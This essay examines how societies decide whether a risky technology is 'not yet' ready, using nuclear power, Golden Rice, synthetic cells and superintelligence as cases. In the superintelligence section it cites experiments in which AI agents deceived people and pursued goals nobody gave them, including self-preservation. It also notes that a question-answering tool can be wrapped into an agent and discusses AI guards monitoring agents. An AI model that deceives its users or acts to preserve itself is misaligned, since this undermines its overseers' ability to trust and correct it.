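# Deciding that a technology is not yet ready: weighing its risks against the benefits forgone

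## The choice between a technology's risks and its lost benefits

Some technologies could bring large benefits but carry risks for everyone, including people who never chose them. Examples include nuclear power, engineered organisms that can spread in the wild, reflecting sunlight to cool the climate, and advanced AI. A household cannot avoid the risk of a reactor accident or an escaped microbe by declining to buy the product, so the decision to go ahead has to be made collectively, whether by a parliament, a regulator, or a group of states.

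Rejecting a technology can also harm people, though the victims are harder to identify. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how regulators have handled such risks, compares the Chernobyl reactor fire of 1986 with coal power. Roughly 35 people died of injuries and acute radiation soon after the fire, and projections put later cancer deaths at about 4,000. Respiratory illness from coal-fired power killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. The comparison covers only deaths, not the loss of towns that people had to leave. Still, a country that burned coal instead of using nuclear reactors would have avoided some deaths but caused others, probably in larger numbers.

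Together, these two points make a plain yes or no often seem the wrong answer to aim for. It helps to separate the goal, which is the benefit people want from a technology (such as a cure or cheap clean energy), from the routes, which are the technical ways of achieving it. A goal usually has several routes, and some are more dangerous than others, so the useful question is which routes to take and when. If a goal has only one route, people still face the yes-or-no question of whether to take it.

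### Four verdicts

A society can reach four verdicts on a technology: go ahead, go ahead with safeguards, not yet, and never. A surgeon reaches the same four verdicts on hip replacements. A fit patient with a worn joint gets the operation. A patient with diabetes gets it too, with closer control of blood sugar. A third patient has a chest infection, which makes a general anaesthetic riskier, so the surgeon sends her home until it clears. A fourth has such a weak heart that he would probably die during the operation, so the surgeon rules it out and treats him with painkillers and physiotherapy.

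The third and fourth patients both go home without a new hip, so the two verdicts look the same that day. But the woman with the infection has a condition to meet, somebody who will check it, and a place on the list. She loses a few more weeks to pain, which is a cost of delay (the benefits lost because something arrives later than it could have). The man faces pain for the rest of his life, less whatever the painkillers relieve, which is a cost of refusal (the benefits lost if it never arrives).

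The same terms apply to technologies. A premature route is one that people judge too dangerous to take now but possibly acceptable later, under stated conditions. A moratorium, or pause, is an agreed or imposed halt on a defined activity, meant to be temporary. An exit condition states what someone must show, and to whom, before the moratorium ends. Relinquishment means giving up a technology or a line of research for good. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree on safety and the public strongly supports going ahead, which makes it a "not yet" rather than a call for relinquishment.

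A verdict of "not yet" is easy to abuse. If nobody writes down the condition for ending the pause, or nobody is responsible for checking it, the pause can become permanent without anyone having argued for that. A patient whose treatment is postponed because of an infection could then wait at home for years. The opposite failure is to end the pause just because time has passed, for example by treating the patient after six weeks even though the infection is still there.

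### Joy's case for relinquishment

The best-known argument for "never" comes from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules) because their products could copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered microbe or a self-copying machine can multiply out of control. He added that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and large facilities, while the newer dangers might need only knowledge, which small groups can get. He feared existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

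Joy first considered other ways to avoid the danger. He thought settling space would leave most people behind. He also thought defensive shields, such as a nanotechnological "immune system" for the biosphere, would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. The only option he saw left was to limit the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He did not want everything stopped, because he granted the technologies' "untold promise", including cures for most diseases, and thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing. But his main worry about genetics was an engineered plague, and he gave no general rule for separating work that leads to a plague from work that leads to better rice.

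Joy cited the United States' unilateral renunciation of biological weapons, and the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons, as proof that relinquishment can happen. They do show that it is possible, but in an easier case, because biological weapons have no medical benefit and a state that renounces them gives up little else. Joy conceded that the commercial and military uses of his three technologies are hard to separate, and that verification would require inspection on an unprecedented scale.

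### The replies

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had set off Joy's alarm, agreed with him about the dangers but objected to the breadth of the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that abandoning whole fields would mean telling millions of people with cancer that research on their treatment had stopped because someone might one day misuse the same techniques. He added that it would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would hold the expertise. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline under which nanotechnologists would forgo devices able to replicate in a natural environment. Another design would make each device get its copying instructions from a central server, which could withhold them.

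He also took comfort from computer viruses, which defenders had kept to a small nuisance. This is the weakest part of his case, because those defenders learn from each outbreak, and if an outbreak could cause extinction, no one might survive the first to learn from it.

Max More, a philosopher and founder of the futurist Extropy Institute, was harsher in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment cannot work because six billion people will never all agree to it, and that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though they are comparatively easy to detect. He also called relinquishment unethical because billions of people would go on dying of diseases that the forbidden technologies might cure.

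These objections conflict slightly, because a ban that everyone ignores prevents few cures, and one that everyone obeys does reduce the danger. More's case is strongest when careful countries comply and reckless ones don't, because the world then loses much of the benefit and keeps most of the risk. How likely this is depends on the technology, mainly on how easily outsiders can detect violations.

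Some of the disagreement is about values, so evidence about enforcement would not settle it. More wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might still be the wrong choice for people who value knowledge and progress. Joy clearly ranked survival higher. But More also left room for voluntarily giving up inherently dangerous means where safer paths exist, and Kurzweil described his difference with Joy as one of "granularity". All three could accept giving up some lines of development, but they disagreed over how many and over whether anyone could enforce the restrictions.

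In *The Proactionary Principle*, which grew out of a 2004 summit, More later turned his side of the quarrel into a rule, offered as the alternative to the precautionary principle (roughly, that protective measures need not wait for full proof of harm). The rule starts from the value of the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Under this rule, decision-makers should estimate the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology and the risks of whatever people use instead. They should consider restrictions only where a harm is both reasonably probable and severe, and then keep them proportionate.

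The proactionary principle is less reckless than its reputation suggests. It permits restrictions, and a revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), refers to responsibilities for people who develop technologies as well as for people who restrict them. Some later advocates went further. One summed up the idea as close to "no pain, no gain" in an interview in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*.

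More's principle gives no clear way to rank dangers that are both unproven and irreversible. It puts proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones, and irreversible harms ahead of temporary ones. Extinction caused by a new technology is hypothetical until it happens, but no harm is more irreversible. It would therefore rank near the bottom under the first rule and at the top under the second.

### Collingridge's dilemma

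Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a different doubt about Joy's proposal. In a reply excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked how people could choose in advance which inventions to forgo when they cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society. The question is fair, but someone who cannot foresee a technology's harms also cannot promise that it is safe.

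David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard statement of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, society could still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

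The second half of the dilemma rests on entrenchment, in which other technologies, jobs and habits grow up around the new technology until changing it means changing them as well. Collingridge described one way this happens in energy supply. Planners assume that demand will grow and build large power stations just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so demand grows and the forecast looks correct. Switching to smaller plants or saving energy then looks risky, even though the building programme helped create the demand.

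He did not think the dilemma hopeless. He advised choosing decisions that people can correct cheaply. That meant keeping several technical options alive, favouring small units with low fixed costs over a few huge ones, and looking for mistakes continually. The record since 1980 gives him some support. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industrial countries have controlled many technological dangers well. Sometimes this was possible because a new machine gave off familiar pollutants, whose harm regulators already understood. In civil aviation, they relied on layers of backup and a small number of competent operators. But regulation usually lagged. Millions of dirty cars were on the roads before anyone began to clean them up. By the article's standard, that pattern is a success only if the environment can absorb the damage without sudden collapse.

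That proviso matters here because correcting errors as they appear works only when the errors leave someone able to correct them.

AI is a current case of entrenchment. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Specialised chips may spread to places that nobody monitors, and economies may come to depend on the systems. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year on the estimates he cites. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours restraint, and the estimates vary so widely that any date for the loss of control is rough. Even allowing for both cautions, a society that waits for clear evidence of harm may get it only as it loses control of the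 technology.

### Why the developer is a poor judge

Early decisions about a technology are hard, but leaving them to the people who know it best is a problem because of who benefits and who is harmed. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable owners and customers, while the harms tend to come later and spread over everyone.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a paper by two MIT economists, models this choice. Society learns about a technology by using it more widely, which may do irreversible damage, or by waiting, which postpones the gains. When one of the choices is irreversible, holding back has option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. The developer in the model learns at least as much as the regulator does, but its payoff is a convex function of society's payoff, so it gives more weight to large gains,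 relative to losses, than society does.

Suppose a technology brings society a gain of 1 if it proves safe and a loss of 9 if it proves harmful. Society should go ahead only if the chance that it is safe exceeds 90 per cent. A developer that collects the whole gain but bears a tenth of the harm would gain 1 or lose 0.9, so it can expect to profit if that chance exceeds about 47 per cent. If the true chance is 80 per cent, the expected value of going ahead is 0.62 for the developer and −1 for society. Even an honest developer that knows the exact probability can therefore make the wrong choice for everyone else.

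The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead with a technology that is too dangerous. Suppose ten developers examine such a technology, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it acceptable. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Real developers read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, but adding a developer can never lower the chance that at least one goes ahead. Competition also pushes firms to go ahead, since a firm that waits may lose the market to one that didn't.

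A public authority is not a neutral judge either. An official who approves a harmful drug will hear from identifiable people it injured, but hardly anyone complains about a cure that never became available. Officials may therefore underestimate the lost benefits, just as developers underestimate the harm, which is a good reason to make both estimates publicly.

### The order of the decision

The steps depend on one another, and a sensible order runs as follows.

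1. Separate the goal from its routes, and find out which routes carry the danger.
2. Estimate the cost of delay and the cost of refusal for each dangerous route, given what the safer ones can deliver.
3. Weigh those costs against the risk under a rule stated in advance. The rule has to settle whose losses count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view counts also the lives of people who may or may not come to exist.
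4. Work out whether waiting pays, which depends on whether the delay will teach anyone anything or make the route safer.
5. Establish that the route is premature. Experts have to judge the danger, as molecular biologists did at Asilomar in 1975, and the public that would bear the risk has to have a say.
6. Write the exit conditions, and name who will decide that someone has met them.
7. Keep the pause in force against rivals who would gain by breaking it. The hardest current case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

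Decision-makers may have to repeat these steps as research progresses. If researchers find a safer route to the same goal, less is lost by refusing the dangerous one, and it may be reasonable to change "not yet" to "never". If the safer route fails, the people waiting for the benefit have a stronger case for allowing the dangerous one.

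## Separating a goal from the routes that lead to it

The danger in a technology often sits in one step. If people can drop that step and still get most of what they wanted, the choice becomes much easier. Finding out takes four pieces of work:

1. List the benefits, each concretely enough that people could tell whether it had arrived. "Cheaper electricity" will do, but "progress in energy" won't.
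2. List the routes to each benefit, including the dull ones already in use.
3. Mark the step in each route that carries the danger.
4. Ask what people would lose if they held back that step and did everything else.

*Differential Technology Development*, by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, mentions vaccines for wild animals that carry disease. Vaccination would mean fewer infected animals, and so fewer infections that cross to people. One cheap route is a vaccine carried by a live virus that spreads from animal to animal by itself, but this is dangerous because nobody can recall a virus once it is passing between hosts. Sandberg names two substitutes, which are delivery without a virus and a virus whose modifications do not pass to its descendants. Animals could still be immunised if the self-spreading version were held back, but it would take more money and labour because people would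 have to get the vaccine to far more of them. Where people cannot reach enough of the animals, holding back that version would forgo the whole benefit.

Marking the dangerous step is an attempt at the general rule that Joy's proposal lacked, and it gives some content to Kurzweil's "fine-grained" relinquishment.

### Differential technology development

Governments and funders can also influence the order in which technologies arrive, an approach called differential technology development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002) because he doubted that bans could be fully enforced. If a technology has commercial value and needs neither rare materials nor large factories, somebody will probably build it. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, since a few violations do little damage, but if a machine can copy itself in the wild, a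 single violation could wipe out humanity.

He argued that people can still change how fast technologies arrive and in what order, and that they should slow down dangerous ones and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology that means working on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. The argument assumes that the defence works once it exists, because developing the self-copying machine later would only postpone the disaster if nothing could stop it.

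Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, reworked the idea as advice for research funders and regulators. They distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing early, and Sandberg's chapter, which draws on their work, supplies examples:

- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, as carbon capture changes a coal plant.
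- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology alone and limit the damage. Encryption that a quantum computer cannot break would fit here.
- Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit in another way, as clean energy does for fossil fuels.

Substitutes matter most for separating a goal from its routes, because they let people reach the goal without taking the dangerous route. Safety and defensive technologies make that route more tolerable, but they work badly when they come late. For example, nuclear weapons began to carry code locks in the 1960s. The military resented the locks, and Sandberg cites a claim that officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

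Solar power is the best evidence that a substitute can catch up. It was expensive at first, and anyone comparing it with coal on price alone would have rejected it. But the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total shipped. After ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold growth, the price is about 11 per cent of its starting level (0.8¹⁰). Prices fell this far only because somebody kept paying for modules before they were competitive. Sandberg prefers this example to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which also sped technology up but took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and were spurred by an arms race.

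Speeding things up has one advantage over stopping them, because a useful safety project may need only one funder who judges it correctly to get started. Having many funders makes this more likely, just as having many developers makes it more likely that one will be reckless. If ten funders judge independently and each has only a 15 per cent chance of backing the project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent.

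This approach requires people to know which technologies are dangerous, and their record is poor. Hiram Maxim claimed that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no use for it, and American engineers translated it for their stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature, as with nuclear weapons, or when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. The effects of general-purpose technologies, such as AI, are hard to foresee and usually mixed, so he expects the approach to work worst for them.

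Sandbrink and colleagues are suitably modest about the approach, offering it as a way to generate options, to be used alongside broader governance of innovation. They say that prediction and control of timing are "sometimes viable". Another version of their paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), adds that the approach may still help late in the spread of a harmful technology.

People who agree on the principle can still disagree about what to delay. Bostrom's own 2002 paper put superintelligence on the list of things to speed up. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would reduce other risks, for instance by shortening the gap between the first dangerous nanomachines and a defence against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Someone who sees superintelligence as the main threat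 can apply the same principle and conclude that it should be delayed. Sandberg reports that the case for early superintelligence is still disputed, though he also thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe. To make their case, people who want superintelligence early would have to show that narrower defences, such as better vaccines and sensors, cannot protect against the other risks it is meant to reduce in time.

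### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a variant called d/acc in an essay of late 2023. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he expanded the "d" into decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive. Buterin wants more technology in general, especially technology that improves people's ability to defend themselves more than their ability to do harm. He worries most that superintelligent AI could lead to doom or to a permanent loss of human control. A newsletter dialogue called *d acc* presents the idea as a reply to e/acc, or effective accelerationism, whose followers are less selective about what they speed up.

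Bostrom's list of technologies to promote included surveillance, because it makes rules easier to enforce. A central authority that watches every laboratory may well catch a rogue one, but it also gains power over everybody else. Buterin's use of the word "decentralized" counts against such an authority, so he and Bostrom could fund quite different things even though they describe their aims in nearly the same words.

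D/acc is less helpful for goals that have nothing to do with defence. It sorts technologies by whether they protect people or threaten them, and a cheaper battery does neither, so somebody still has to list the routes to developing one.

### The benefits hoped for from superintelligence

People who want superintelligence often hope it will bring new drugs, clean energy, faster science and an end to routine labour. Researchers disagree somewhat about which step towards it is dangerous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger comes from agency. Companies are building systems that plan, act and pursue goals by themselves across almost every task a person can do. The paper cites experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals that nobody had given them, including self-preservation. These experiments show that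 such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), Anthony Aguirre attributes the danger to AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose all at once. He would close the "gates" to AI with this combination of properties. On the essay's website, he compares this to limits that governments have already set on nuclear technology and human bioengineering.

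If either diagnosis is right, there are at least four less dangerous routes.

Using existing models more widely needs no new invention, so people can measure what this route delivers before they rely on it. It is less dangerous but not safe, because Bengio and colleagues trace the risks to current training methods, which also produced the existing models. It also cannot solve problems that are beyond those models. "Existing" needs a cutoff date, because otherwise every new release would count and the route would eventually include superintelligence.

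**Specialised systems** are very good at one thing. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which doesn't need to make plans or run errands. But narrow systems can also be dangerous. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Gillum, Carr and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI design tools are widening the range of things biologists can build. The same tools make it harder to catch dangerous DNA orders by comparing them with known sequences. Specialised systems are also little help with problems that cut across fields or that nobody has defined yet.

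Aguirre's alternative is Tool AI, meaning powerful, trustworthy AI that remains a tool in human hands. In a chapter called *Engineering the future*, he argues that closing the gates would not mean giving up the promise of AI, because people could keep building many other kinds. He also writes that humanity would be choosing not to replace itself "at least for a while", which leaves room for a verdict of "not yet". Show notes for his interview with the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, describe purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, with legal liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the system. So far, the case for this approach rests mostly on the existence of useful narrow tools, and it is still unclear whether much more powerful ones would remain tools.

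In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose developing Scientist AI, a system with no agency. They say it could help researchers speed up science, including AI safety research, and act as a guardrail on agents that other people build anyway. The experiments they cite concern the dangers of agents, so they support looking for an alternative but give no reason to think Scientist AI would be as useful as agents.

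The table lists the four routes against the four benefits. The entries for existing models and specialised systems describe kinds of work that such systems already do in some form, while those for tool AI and Scientist AI describe what the designs would allow if they worked.

| Benefit | Existing models | Specialised systems | Tool AI | Scientist AI | What may stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
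| Drug discovery | Search papers, suggest candidates, analyse data | Predict protein shapes, design molecules | Combine narrow tools while chemists choose what to make | Estimate which explanation of a disease fits the data | Decades of research within a few years |
| Clean energy | Help with design, software and paperwork | Forecast demand, screen battery materials | Advise the people who run the grid | Predict which materials will work | Perhaps little, since plants and power lines take time to build |
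| Scientific research | Write code, check arguments, solve set problems | Excel within one field | Carry out tasks that a researcher sets | Weigh hypotheses, plan informative experiments | Research that runs without people |
| Routine labour | Draft, program and answer queries, with a person checking | Do one physical or clerical job | Raise each worker's output | Very little, since it does not act | Work without a supervisor |

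Delaying superintelligence would set back clean energy less than other goals. Solar modules became cheap through mass production and steady investment, without superintelligence, and the costs of other low-carbon sources have followed similar curves.

Relief from routine labour is the benefit these routes reduce most, because it depends almost entirely on autonomy, which is also the dangerous property. An assistant that needs constant supervision doesn't save anyone much work. Sandberg similarly objected that restricting what AI systems may do rules out many of their most valuable uses, such as driving a car. He thought it more promising to give a system good motives than to restrict an unruly one. This is the only route here that could deliver full autonomy, but it requires making an autonomous system safe, which the other routes avoid having to do.

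For drugs and science, the routes differ mainly in speed. Someone who expects superintelligence to do fifty years of medical research in five can fairly object that research assistants would be much slower. Whether that objection is decisive depends on how many people would die in the meantime and how likely the forecast is to be right.

### Defining a route by its dangerous properties

Once people decide to hold a route back, they need to define what it includes. Product names are a bad way to do this because one name can cover very different things. The term "synthetic cells", for example, covers capsules that researchers build from biological molecules to imitate some process of life. The US National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) describes a range of them, from a fatty bubble with a few enzymes inside, which cannot reproduce, to a bacterium with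 a synthetic genome, which can. A ban or permit that used the term "synthetic cells" would apply to both.

Current American rules for laboratory research rely heavily on where a genetic sequence comes from and which known organism it resembles. As a result, according to Gillum and colleagues, two sensors that cannot reproduce and would last equally long in the environment may get different reviews just because one of them contains DNA.

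The National Academies committee suggests eleven questions instead. The first two are whether the cell contains genetic material and whether it replicates. The other nine are mostly about behaviour and setting. They include where people will use the cell, how long it will persist, whether it can evolve, and whether the research would make it easier for someone to build a harmful organism. A cell that makes an antibiotic in a patient's gut needs different checks from a similar one that makes fertiliser in a field.

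No single property is enough to show that a cell is low risk, although reviewers often treat an inability to replicate as if it were. A cell that breaks down pollution may have to survive in the soil for a long time to work, whether or not it multiplies, so the list should include persistence separately.

Gillum and colleagues add sixteen questions about benefits, and two are especially useful for separating a goal from the routes to it. One is what makes the new technology better than existing options, so that nobody accepts a risk for a marginal gain. The other is whether the feature that produces the benefit also produces the danger. Some bacteria with rewritten genetic codes resist the viruses that ruin batches in factories, but nobody yet knows whether that resistance would also help them survive outside. If it would, holding back the dangerous property would mean losing the benefit,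 and people would have to rely on containment or find another way to make the product. One of the paper's authors works for the National Academies, so its approval of the committee's framework is unsurprising, but this example doesn't depend on that approval.

Other fields have similar lines. In genome editing, the line is between changes to body cells and changes that descendants inherit. In mirror-image biology, it is between molecules and organisms that can reproduce. For AI, an advantage of Aguirre's combination of ability, autonomy and generality is that developers cannot avoid the rule by renaming a product.

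Properties are harder to check than names, though. The committee concedes that researchers may not be able to tell early on whether a synthetic cell can evolve, and advises them to check again as the design grows more complex or moves to a new setting. AI models also need repeated checks because they can become more autonomous after release, such as when a customer connects one to a web browser and a bank account.

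### Where a separation breaks down

The most serious problem with tool AI and Scientist AI is that people can use a safe system to build a dangerous one. If a system only answers questions but answers them very well, a programmer could write a short loop that queries it for the action that would best achieve some goal, carries out that action, and repeats. The result would be an agent whose most difficult component was developed through the safe approach.

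One reply is that turning the tool into an agent is a separate step, which people can identify and restrict. The developer can limit access, refuse certain uses and accept liability for what customers build. This is plausible while a few companies run the system on their own computers. It is much less plausible once anyone can download a copy, because Sandberg's survey of past bans found that they tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to spread and widely wanted. Bengio and colleagues also reply that the same system could guard against agents, but this works only if the guard is at least as capable as the agents it watches. An outside team can try every few months to turn the tool into an agent and record how long it takes. If the time keeps falling, the separation is weakening.

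A safe route may also be slower or worse. Solar power is a good and common counterexample, but it shows only that substitutes can catch up. Factories make standard solar modules by the million, and products like that usually get cheaper with practice. Scientist AI may not be that kind of product. Supporters of a safe route should say in advance how far behind it is and how quickly they expect the gap to close. They should measure the benefit itself, such as working drugs or the price of a unit of electricity, because spending is weak evidence of progress. If the gap stops closing for several years, the goal probably depends on the dangerous route more than they thought.

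Substitutes can bring their own dangers. The National Academies report includes designs that avoid the uncontrolled growth of an engineered microbe but may leave behind genetic material or unfamiliar breakdown products. The remedy is to put the substitute through the same four steps as the original. It is a warning sign if monitoring keeps revealing harms that nobody had listed.

Even a safe route that works can lose to a dangerous one in the market. An employer who replaces a supervised tool with an agent saves the supervisor's wages, and competitors then feel they have to follow. Sandberg accepts that differential development fails when the parties see the contest as zero-sum, and he notes that a shared sense of importance was rarely enough by itself to advance green technology. Governments can help the safer route compete by making the owners of agents pay for the harm they cause, by subsidising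 or buying the safer product, or by limiting computing power and favouring chips that can run models but not train them. These measures have to cover the main competitors, or the business will move elsewhere. If the safe route fails, the first sign will probably be that companies on it still sell a "tool" but make each version work longer without human approval, because customers will pay for that.

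## Estimating the cost of delay and of refusal

Holding back a dangerous route deprives people of any benefits that other routes don't deliver in time. Estimating that loss requires five numbers, but public claims about the harm done by a ban often use only one or two.

### The calculation

1. Estimate the yearly benefit once the technology is in use, in a unit that people can count, such as deaths prevented.
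2. Multiply by the number of years by which the technology arrives late.
3. Multiply by the share of the delay that the decision caused, since some of it might have happened anyway.
4. Multiply by the chance that the technology would have worked.
5. Subtract what substitutes deliver to the same people in the meantime.

Suppose a new drug could save 10,000 lives a year but reaches patients eight years late. A moratorium caused half of the delay, and manufacturing problems caused the other half. When the moratorium began, the drug had a 50 per cent chance of working. The expected loss from the moratorium is 10,000 × 8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20,000 lives.

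An older drug saves 4,000 of the same patients each year while they wait, or 16,000 over the four years that the moratorium added. Only half of them count here, because if the new drug had failed, patients would have taken the old one with or without a moratorium. Subtracting 8,000 leaves a cost of delay of 12,000 lives.

| Change to the example | Before substitutes | Substitutes | Cost of delay |
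|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Yearly benefit halved | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Years of delay halved | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Share due to the decision halved | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Chance of working halved | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Old drug half as effective | 20,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

Halving the yearly benefit reduces the estimate the most, because the old drug already saves most of the people a weaker new drug would save. Small errors also multiply. If an advocate has doubled each of the first four factors, the true loss is 250 lives instead of 12,000.

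The loss from refusal can be estimated from the same numbers as the loss from delay, but it has no end date. In the example, society loses an expected 3,000 lives for each year without the drug, or 150,000 over fifty years. The total stops growing only if somebody finds a substitute that works as well.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice carries two added genes that make its grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half die within a year of losing their sight. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates what India lost because farmers there did not start growing the rice in 2002, when its developers had expected the first commercial varieties.

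The estimate is in disability-adjusted life years, each a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. India lost about 2.3 million of these a year to vitamin A deficiency. On pessimistic assumptions about its effect, golden rice would have saved about 204,000 a year, or 2.04 million over ten years. The estimate then discounts future years by 3 per cent a year, as health economists commonly do. The discounted saving was 5.57 million life-years for a start in 2002 and 4.14 million for a start in 2012, so the delay meant a loss of about 1.42 million.

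In the terms of the calculation above, Wesseler and Zilberman set both the share of the delay due to the decision and the chance of success at 100 per cent. They defend the first by arguing that patents had not delayed the crop and that the main obstacle was the regulation of genetically engineered crops. They also point out that substitutes such as supplements, fortified foods and better diets had been available for years without solving the problem. Some of their other choices make the estimate too low, such as leaving out stunted growth because researchers had not fully established that vitamin A deficiency causes it.

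Some critics reply that the crop itself was late, and the paper partly supports them. Forms of Golden Rice contain between 1.6 and 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and breeders developed richer lines after the first prototype of 1999. A child would have to eat about 22 times as much of the weakest form as of the strongest to get the same amount of beta-carotene. A variety released in 2002 might therefore have helped much less than a later one.

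The delay caused by regulation is hard to separate from the time needed for breeding. Regulators preferred plants without the antibiotic-resistance genes that developers use as markers, and removing those genes takes a long time. If the approval process caused only half of the ten-year delay, the loss would be about 700,000 life-years, which is still very large for a single country.

Wesseler and Zilberman also asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared for waiting to make sense. They assumed that new information would settle the matter after ten years on average, with an even chance that the fears would prove unfounded. The smallest irreversible harm that would justify waiting is then

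G = N × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h)

where N is the net value of introducing the rice at once ($2.76 billion), μ is the discount rate (0.02955), q is the chance that the fears are unfounded (0.5) and h is the yearly rate at which the answer arrives (0.1). The fraction comes to 0.61, and G to about $1.7 billion. With optimistic assumptions about the rice, it rises to $11.6 billion.

Treating this sum as a measure of the opposition's power goes too far, because the model would give the same number if officials had hesitated for reasons unrelated to campaigners. The life-years are a better guide to the harm caused by the delay.

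### Germany's nuclear phase-out

In Germany, the substitute for nuclear power also did harm, so the last step of the calculation increased the estimated loss. Nuclear plants supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity before the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Within months, Germany had permanently closed eight of its seventeen reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022.

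In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2020), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017, including demand, weather and fuel prices. They used it to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced with and without the nuclear plant closures. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of this, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest.

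"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" estimates that the extra air pollution from the phase-out killed more than 1,100 people a year. It puts the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for those deaths, $1.8 billion for climate damage and $1.6 billion for more expensive generation. The reductions in accident risk and nuclear waste were worth only about $0.2 billion a year.

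It is much clearer that the closures did net harm than how much harm they did. The $8.7 billion estimate relies partly on damage figures from a report by Europe Beyond Coal, which campaigns against coal power. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from air-quality monitors instead, they got $4.3 billion. They call the two results consistent, although one is twice the other. Part of the gap may arise because the second method counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, and smoke travels further. Lowering the monetary value assigned to a life from $7.9 million to $3 million reduces the total cost to $6.4 billion.

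The journal version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), puts the cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The count of 1,100 deaths comes from the earlier working paper, so it deserves some caution. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that the later work used data up to 2019, and that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost power after the team allowed for faster investment in renewables.

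The working paper also calculates how likely a disaster would have to be to justify the cost of the closures. At $12 billion a year, closing the reactors early costs about $250 billion over 21 years. On the highest estimates, the Fukushima accident cost about $750 billion, so the chance of a similar accident in Germany over the same period would have to be about one in three.

Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world has an even chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors. If German reactors were as risky as the average, the chance of an accident there over 21 years was at most about 1 per cent. Even at the lowest published cost of €3 billion a year, the closures would be worth the cost only if that chance were at least about 9 per cent.

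All this applies to closing reactors while coal plants are still available to replace them. If Germany had closed its coal plants first, it could have closed its reactors later with far fewer deaths.

### The American drug lag

Since 1962, American law has required companies to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Critics blamed the law for a "drug lag", in which American patients waited longer than Europeans for some medicines. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the loss. He used data from the years before the law to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it, and the actual number was far lower. He concluded that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones.

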